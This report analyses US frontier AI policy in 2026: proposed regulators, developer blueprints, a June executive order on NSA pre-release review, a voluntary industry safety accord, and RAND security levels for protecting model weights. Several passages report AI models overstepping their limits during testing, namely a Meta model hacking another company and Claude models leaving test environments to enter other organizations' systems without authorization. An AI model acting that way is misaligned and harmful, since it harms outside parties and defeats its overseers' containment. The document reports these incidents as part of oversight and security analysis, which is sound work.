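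Meta prefers an internal check. Mark Zuckerberg said in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). Such a board can stop a release faster than any agency, but only while the company allows it to. The same month, after a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. A veto over releases would not have prevented the hack, because it happened before any release.

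There is little evidence of Amazon's position. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as did OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to Controlplane Labs' *They asked for regulation*. That suggests Amazon is willing to accept some outside rules, but it doesn't show whether the company would accept a government veto over releases.

### A regulator modeled on FINRA

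The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who have to belong to it and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can add to its rules or delete them. Such a body appeals as a model for AI because it can pay market salaries and change its tests quickly.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most complete design. Thomas proposed the idea in April, before Google or Hassabis took it up. Under his plan, developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join the body. Their models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use them. A company that disputed a decision could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. A levy on computing providers would pay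 for the body's engineers, at around $1 million a year each, so that no single developer controlled the budget.

To prevent capture by industry, Thomas relies mainly on a board where independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three seats (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry). A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. He would also let the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. American companies could deploy an open-weight model only if it had passed testing and appeared on a government register.

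Thomas accepts that, under the Constitution, a private body can't make binding rules on its own authority, so the proposed design has the government approve each rule before it takes effect. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, raises a broader objection based on the history of finance, arguing that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That is a fair warning for AI, because no agency yet has the kind of authority that the Securities and Exchange Commission has over FINRA, and without such a supervisor the private body's members would be regulating themselves.

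The Trump administration came close to creating a new AI regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and officials circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29, the White House and the companies agreed to an accord instead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

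### How positions moved from 2023 to 2026

Altman proposed licensing for frontier models in 2023. Licensing is a strong form of control because a government can refuse or revoke a license. By March 2025 OpenAI was offering voluntary tests in return for relief from state laws. Its June 2026 blueprint returned to compulsory testing but did not include a government power to refuse a release.

Anthropic moved more steadily toward regulation. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices, reasoning that disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. Amodei says this evidence now exists, chiefly in the security flaws that Mythos Preview found. The argument is coherent, but it depends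 on one company's judgment of when the risks became clear enough.

OpenAI shifted again on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to pass mandatory rules based on capability before it adjourned. He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and another on standards for AI auditors, and said OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He also wanted developers to notify any organization whose security their models breached during development or testing, which would cover cases like Meta's.

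In the larger change, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop, and that these should take priority over faster progress. OpenAI would also work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without the government. Lehane did not say who would order a company to stop if it disagreed, and did not withdraw the blueprint's line that CAISI should not block releases. OpenAI had therefore accepted that some models should wait, but not that a public body should have the power to delay them.

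### Are the tests good enough to carry a law?

Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that much of it depends on measurements that don't exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests for cyber and weapons risks lack an agreed method. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although its duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on that term. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

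OpenAI responds by proposing stages, with CAISI developing the testing methods before testing becomes compulsory. But CAISI would develop them with the companies it tests, and Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. She would accept industry's help if CAISI published its methods, outsiders validated them, and the public body had the final say. As a similar safeguard, the standards body Hassabis proposes would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

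Anthropic's proposal relies less on any single score, because evaluators would judge a company's whole case for safety. This works better while the science is immature, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who the evaluator is. Amodei warns that a rigid list of requirements can lead companies to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that hardly matter, and says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policies.

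The poor quality of tests is a strong argument against automatically banning any model that scores above a set threshold, but a much weaker one against compulsory testing, which is one way the tests would improve. The objection is also stronger for some risks than others. Testers can already measure how far a model gets in breaking into a network, but they have no comparable measure for loss of control.

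### Delay and the missed deadline

Developers worry that a slow agency could hold up a useful model for months without ever rejecting it. OpenAI's deadline removes that danger. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi found a time-limited evaluation without a veto hard to argue with, since the developer gets a useful test with little delay.

If CAISI is overloaded, some models could legally be released without a completed evaluation. For example, if five developers each release a model every six weeks and every model needs evaluation, CAISI would have about 43 to evaluate a year. With two teams and three weeks per evaluation, it could finish about 34, leaving about nine incomplete. These numbers are invented, but 43 is about as many evaluations as CAISI had completed in its whole history by May 2026. A developer with something to hide could also release its model in a busy month, when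 CAISI would be less likely to finish evaluating it.

Khan calls this the crux of the blueprint, because an overloaded regulator gives permission by default. She suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or granting it a limited extension when it runs late. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year, and she expects shortages of staff and classified computing to constrain the agency more than the cost of running the tests. An extension of two or three weeks seems a modest delay to accept. It would keep the agency from stalling indefinitely, which developers fear, and a model could no longer go untested just because the queue was long.

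Anthropic's plan avoids a single queue for testing by having developers engage their own evaluators. That requires enough qualified evaluators, and Anthropic admits that the field is not yet mature.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A company that picks and pays its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigor, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to declare their financial ties, and a common industry fund could pay them. They would also publish their reviews, which would let other researchers spot weak ones.

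The audits Google proposes would be easier on the company being audited. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, the company could respond to problems before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Publishing a list of security weaknesses would help attackers, but keeping the report confidential would prevent anyone outside the FARO from judging whether the auditor had been too lenient.

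Khan questions whether private evaluators are needed at all, since there are only about five frontier developers. Outside assessors make sense when a government has more work than it can handle, as with the many cloud services that federal agencies buy. Here, government staff could do the testing themselves, which might be faster to set up and would keep the work close to classified information. Anthropic also says that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. The main difficulty is staffing. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, and Khan notes that hiring from the developers creates conflicts of interest, which call for recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

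### A veto in political hands

A president might misuse an agency's power to block a model, either to punish a company that had criticized the government or to help a friend's company by delaying its rival. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a similar argument for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas says the risk has grown because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An agency's formal independence therefore no longer offers much protection.

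Anthropic's limits on the agency address much of this. An official who disliked a developer couldn't block its model without citing one of the four violations, and a judge could check whether that violation had happened. But the limits could also stop the agency from acting on its own scientists' view. Suppose Alder and its evaluator both rate the biological risk as low, while government scientists with access to secret intelligence think it is high. If Congress confined the agency to the listed violations, it would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, or had lacked time or access.

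Leaving this power out of the law doesn't stop a government from using it. In the summer of 2026 the administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI through export controls and informal pressure, without any testing statute. Zvi argues that if a test result is alarming enough, the security agencies will act whether or not a law tells them to, and the companies will go along. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Zvi quotes, wants a civilian agency to do mostly unclassified testing so that the testing doesn't turn into a licensing system by stealth. If officials will step in anyway, a narrow written power with a right of appeal looks safer for developers than an unwritten one.

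### Is publishing the result enough?

OpenAI's plan depends on the consequences of CAISI publishing a bad finding. Customers might stay away, insurers might refuse cover, and a court might later ask why the company had ignored the warning. For most products, that would be a serious deterrent. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which is before Congress, takes a similar approach. It would require developers to give the NSA access 21 days before release but would not let the agency refuse approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

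Khan thinks disclosure and liability can work for most of the framework, though the liability part is incomplete. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits but doesn't say how careful a company must be, who may sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defense. Khan thinks the approach is weakest for catastrophes, since damages paid afterward don't undo an epidemic. Disclosure also works poorly for biological findings, because CAISI would have to keep the details secret and customers and courts would see only a vague version.

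Cyber risks are somewhat easier to manage, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Amodei argues that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because the attacker has a strong advantage and the harm could be far greater. The case for letting a government stop a release is therefore strongest for biological risks. A government could give an agency this power without making it open-ended. One option in Anthropic's framework is a temporary order, only for imminent catastrophic risks, that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

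## What review of new models did the White House set up, and does it match the requests?

On June 2, 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. In September the White House added a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. OpenAI had proposed roughly this combination of government testing and private audits. But it wanted a law that would put a civilian agency in charge of the testing and make developers publish the agency's findings, and neither the order nor the accord does that.

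### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser and that Anthropic thought too dangerous for public release. According to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Mythos partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety from an administration that had mostly left developers alone until then.

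Defense One (2026) reported that an early outline of the order would have asked developers for access to a model 90 days before its public release. AISI had estimated the lead over open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, so a 90-day wait would have used up between two fifths and three quarters of it. Companies complained of overregulation, and Trump called off the signing planned for May 21. He signed a milder order less than two weeks later, O'Brien (2026) reported.

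It is hard to tell how much the complaints changed the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, one day after the cancelled ceremony. The wait shrank from 90 days to 30 at some point, either before that draft or as one of the few later changes.

### How the review works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the lead to the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified set of tests of how good a model is at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for how developers submit models for review.

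While a model is still under development, its developer can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber abilities against the benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Trump also told CISA in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

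In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although press reports generally describe them as a period before public release. The order puts no limit on the partners' stage, so the public could wait a good deal longer than 30 days. If a developer gave the government a model on September 1 and the partners got it on October 1, then needed six weeks for repairs, the public would get it in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the government did. That is not far short of the 90 days in the early outline, although the developer might be earning money from its partners in the meantime. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer could offer less.

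Only cyber ability counts toward the threshold. That fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about defending computer networks. For example, Trump told agencies to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

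Because the review selects models for their hacking ability, it could miss one that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. Strong general-purpose models tend to be good at both, which makes this gap smaller, but the review could easily miss a model specialized in biology. CAISI's agreements with five developers allow tests for biological risks, but those agreements are also voluntary, and the order doesn't connect them to the new review.

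### GPT-5.6 arrives before the rules do

The first prominent case was GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5. On June 26 OpenAI released it only as a limited preview, because the government had asked it to. The government cleared a wider release in July. Neither the benchmark nor the framework was due until August 1, so neither the officials who made the request nor OpenAI had settled rules to follow.

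A limited preview resembles the trusted-partner stage in the order and gives defenders a similar head start. The value of that head start depends on how defenders use it. The clearinghouse for software flaws was due by July 2, six days into the preview, so defenders had at best a new system for sharing what they found.

OpenAI's cooperation is compatible with its blueprint, which opposed giving CAISI any power to block a release. A company can oppose a legal veto and still agree to a request, and outsiders cannot tell whether it agreed because it found the request reasonable or because it thought refusing would be unwise.

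### A framework the public cannot read

On August 4, three days after the deadline, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the document, so only a select group of companies would know the details. Those companies could choose whether to take part.

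The benchmark has to be secret for much the same reasons as tests of weapons knowledge, but the review procedure does not. Knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision, or what a developer can do if it disagrees doesn't help anyone attack a power grid. Keeping those points secret mainly makes it harder to hold officials to them.

The secrecy can also distort competition. Smaller developers objected to it, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. For example, a security firm chosen as a trusted partner could work with a new model for weeks before its competitors saw it, and a firm left off the list would have no published criteria to cite in an appeal. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so company size alone doesn't determine who has seen the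 rules. Other companies, researchers, customers and most of the public have not seen them.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A staged release works best for these models because the developer can widen access gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But open-weight models need early testing most, and a developer planning to publish weights could still give the NSA a copy first.

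The omission matters less if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones. The government would then usually see a given level of cyber ability in a closed model some months before it appeared in an open one, and could warn defenders. But officials would still not know how well a particular open model's safeguards hold up once anyone can try to remove them. A wider framework would still not reach every developer, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their makers have little reason to submit them to an American intelligence agency.

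### Licensing in practice?

Critics argue that the arrangement amounts to unofficial licensing. OpenAI didn't need permission to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it held back when officials asked and they later gave the go-ahead, much as would happen if it needed a license. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

The government's requests to developers have more force because it holds other powers over them. On June 12, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the administration restricted Anthropic's models through export controls. Any developer that received a request after that would have had to consider the possible consequences of refusing. The government is also a large customer, and it helps choose the partners who get covered models first.

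The administration answers that companies remain free to decline. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House contrasts the order with what it calls President Biden's top-down approach and says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry". The administration can also point to a clause in the order that disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

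Under that clause, as worded in the Federal Register, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement. This is weaker than Defense One's description of the order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing. An agency can't cite the section as its source of power, but it keeps any power it has under other laws, such as those on export controls, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve that authority. The clause therefore did not prevent the June 12 restriction, which came ten days after Trump signed the order.

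Under another provision, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can complain, but it can't sue under the order. It may therefore face some of the delay of licensing without the listed grounds and right of appeal in Anthropic's plan.

Representative Don Beyer, co-chairman of the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, made the opposite complaint, that the order still allows companies to release powerful systems. His complaint and the licensing one can both be right. Companies that depend on good relations with Washington may treat a request as mandatory, but those that don't care can ignore the whole process, and they are presumably the ones that most need checking.

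One preview is weak evidence of a hidden licensing system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly with a model that is good at hacking. If a developer refused a similar request and faced no consequences, that would strongly support the administration's account.

### Should the NSA or CAISI do the testing?

OpenAI's blueprint would put CAISI in charge of evaluations. Trump's order gives the leading role to the NSA instead and doesn't mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others, when they design the benchmark and the framework. When the NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered, the order has the director consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon, but not Commerce.

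There is a reasonable case for the NSA. Its staff know how skilled attackers break into well-defended networks, and it already has the security-cleared staff and secure computers needed for a classified test. Biden also gave the agency a similar task in 2024. Building the same capacity at CAISI would take years of hiring, and the government has struggled to hire. The Tech Force, a federal recruitment program for technical staff begun in December 2025, had hired only ten people by early June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

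The main argument for CAISI is that outsiders can check its work, as they can with its published reports on Chinese models. One critic quoted by Nolan wanted the review in an agency outside the national security apparatus, "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI also works on biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's benchmark does not cover.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Part of its job is to break into foreign computers, and an unreleased model that finds unknown flaws would be very useful for that. The agency could be tempted to keep a flaw for its own operations when it should be helping to repair it. Trump's order calls for confidentiality rules and limits on how the government uses the models it receives. But the details of those limits belong in a framework that the public can't read, so outsiders can't judge whether they would restrain the agency.

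Dividing the work would avoid much of this. The NSA could write and run the secret cyber tests, while CAISI handled the other risks, made the formal decision and published as much of the result as it safely could. Developers would also deal with just one office. Currently, the same model might go to CAISI under a company's own agreement and to the NSA under the order, and both might ask for access in the busiest weeks before a release.

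### The September order and accord

On September 29 Trump met company leaders and signed two documents. One was the order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If later rules use the new term, its definition will help determine which systems they cover.

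The other document was a two-page accord formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It should watch for risks including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that its models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third,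 an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The accord goes further than the June order by covering biological and chemical risks and by applying during training, before there is a finished model to review. Accidents can happen before then, and the hack by Meta's model was not the only one. By September, OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without authorization.

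The audits are much weaker than the ones Anthropic proposed. Anthropic wanted evaluators to publish their reviews, and even the confidential reports Google proposed would have gone to a regulator. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Independent directors can put pressure on a chief executive, and they must take a bad report seriously. But their duty is to the company, and a catastrophe could harm the public far more than it harms shareholders.

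The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories did agree that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation that still leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

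### The Super Intelligence Force sets dates

On the day Trump signed the accord, he was also planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which seems to have grown out of that plan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, also leads it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names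 national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The NSA got the leading part in the review in June, and with Clayton's appointment, intelligence officials now have the most prominent role in both of the administration's arrangements for frontier models. The FTC's involvement could also matter, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a developer that advertised its safety pledges while breaking them might face a case. Such a case is far from certain, since a promise to the president is different from an ordinary advertising claim.

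The accord set no deadlines, but the six companies accepted some after a meeting with the Force, and the White House published them on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

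The dates are public and close, so a broken promise would soon show. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal and due a month after the auditors start. A company could therefore choose its own auditor, write an undemanding standard and pass. Hiring auditors first might help if they get a say in the standards, but the published commitments don't require a company to listen to them.

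### Requests and arrangements compared

The arrangements most closely match the requests that would require the least of companies. Google wanted the government to have early access to some models, and OpenAI offered voluntary testing in its 2025 letter. Both now exist in some form. The June 2026 requests that needed an act of Congress have mostly not been met. An executive order can't create a new legal duty for developers unless a statute authorizes it.

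| Request | Who made it | Arrangement by early December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access to some models | Google, June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model | Close |
| National security tests with classified computing | Anthropic, March 2025 | Classified benchmark for cyber only; CAISI's separate agreements allow classified tests of other risks | Partial |
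| Voluntary testing through one federal office, with relief from state laws | OpenAI, March 2025 | Testing is voluntary but involves several agencies; the June order leaves state laws alone | Partial |
| Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | OpenAI, June 2026 | No duty to submit a model; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | None |
| No government power to block a release | OpenAI, June 2026 | The June order authorizes no licensing, but officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and agencies keep their other powers | On paper |
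| Published findings | OpenAI and Anthropic, June 2026 | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework, audit reports to the company's board | None |
| Power to block or deter dangerous releases, with appeal to a court | Anthropic, June 2026 | No such power in the order or the accord, and no right to sue under the order | None |
| Regular outside audits or evaluations | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, June 2026 | Six companies to hire auditors by December 31, with no date for finishing an audit | Partial |

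## What do developers want done to stop model weights being stolen?

Under the June 2026 order, a new model may go first to the NSA, then to a group of trusted partners, and only later to the public. Each additional organization with access gives thieves another possible route. Developers had asked for help against theft well before the order. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for warnings about spies, faster security clearances and standards for the data centers that hold model weights. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress to make protecting the weights a legal duty, but neither specified the level of security required.

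### Who might steal a model?

Most of the debate uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone might gain access to the weights.

Intruders can break in over a network. Employees can misuse their access for money, out of anger or under threat. A supplier of software, equipment or services can let an attacker in, knowingly or not. Spies may get close enough to the machines to tamper with them or eavesdrop. Spending on network security doesn't make up for an unguarded building or a bribed engineer, so a company has to defend against all of these at once.

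A thief has a lot to gain from stealing model weights. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could spend $78 million running a stolen copy and generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

RAND's scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

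| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, sign-off by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
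| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

The layers show why the upper levels cost so much more. If each layer fails with probability p, and the layers fail independently, then an attacker gets past all n of them with probability

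P = pⁿ

If each layer has a one in ten chance of failing, and the layers fail independently, two fail together once in 100 attempts, four once in 10,000, and eight once in 100 million. These figures are only illustrative, and independence is hard to achieve. An engineer whose job takes him through five of the eight layers has only three left to get past. That is one reason the experts agreed so widely that insiders are a major risk, which SL2 doesn't cover at all.

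The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The requirements for the upper levels are therefore informed judgments that nobody has tested in public, and RAND says its lists are not a compliance standard.

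The attackers at each level may also get stronger. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top level, warns that AI models will increasingly make attackers with few resources more capable. A system that can stop a criminal gang today might not stop it once the gang has a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could protect model weights on an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice. It said a company would probably need help from the national security agencies.

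Since then, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force has begun to write down what SL5 would take. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that the people named don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

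In the draft's design, the whole research network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only software that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on the rate at which data can leave each enclave protects the weights even if other defenses fail. This works because the files are so big:

time to copy out = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

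A fast office connection of ten gigabits a second could copy a two-terabyte model out in about 27 minutes. If the enclave lets out only one megabyte a second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. Text takes up roughly four bytes a token, so that limit still allows about 250,000 tokens of answers a second. That might be enough for a company's own researchers, but a popular chatbot would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

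Training is harder to fit into this design because companies may want to train one model across several sites, which then have to exchange very large updates. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit could make such training infeasible, and speculate that staff could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day.

Security for running finished models is further along. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities that builders could start on now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because the software would be fixed, connections few and physical access restricted, RAND recommends these centers mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They could protect a model that the military uses, but the same model would still need protection in the laboratory that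 trained it, where hundreds of people may be changing the software every day.

Thieves also want the techniques that make models better, which are scattered outside the weights in code, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with these techniques. Limiting the data that leaves a building won't fully protect them, because a researcher can give some of them away in a short conversation.

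### The requests of 2025

Anthropic's letter to the White House contained eight requests on the security of AI companies. The one that depends most on government is sharing threat intelligence. Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels between the leading developers and the intelligence agencies, similar to the information-sharing centers that banks and power companies have. An agency that learned of a foreign group's interest in a developer could tell the developer what to look for. The developer would search its own records and report what it found, and the agency could warn other developers. Developers would also report foreign actors they saw misusing their models. Anthropic wanted the agencies to make foreign rivals' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection, partly to support export controls.

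An unclassified warning can reach an engineer within minutes, but the agency may have to leave out how it knows about the threat, or even whom it suspects. A classified warning can include more detail, but fewer people are allowed to read it, which is why Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for industry staff. Clearances don't solve the problem completely, because a cleared security chief may have to order an expensive change without being able to tell colleagues why.

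Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called for government and industry to work more closely on cyber defense and for the Coalition for Secure AI and the Frontier Model Forum to be expanded, according to TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security*. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence with one another, since competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law. Microsoft's membership in the Frontier Model Forum is weak evidence of what it wants the government to do about theft.

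The White House took up part of this in the *2025 AI Action Plan*. It told the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, but that passage doesn't mention security clearances. It also called for an AI information-sharing center led by Homeland Security. The center is meant for critical infrastructure as a whole, so it would suit a power company that uses AI as much as an AI developer trying to protect its weights from a foreign state.

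### Standards and encrypted computing

Anthropic wanted NIST to write security standards for the clusters of machines that train and run models. Standards exist for ordinary data centers, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites are a separate class because they hold so much value in one place. A standard would give companies, customers and insurers a common measure of security. It could also give a company's security team something to cite when colleagues complained about the inconvenience.

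The Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centers, though under a heading about military and intelligence use. A year later, NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the draft as carrying out that part of the plan. For a workshop that July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data center security. Sixteen months after Anthropic's letter, NIST had a draft analysis but not yet a standard.

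Anthropic also asked NIST for technical standards on confidential computing. Companies can encrypt weights in storage and on the move, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't see into. It works in steps:

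1. The chip makes a short digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
2. A separate server checks the signature, to confirm that the chip is genuine, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
3. If they match, the server releases the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights, does its calculations and encrypts the results again before they leave the protected area.

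RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the machine's central processor instead of the AI chip itself, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. A developer can't fix these gaps with its own software. Chip features take years to design, so a clear standard would be most useful if it came early enough for Nvidia and its competitors to build to it.

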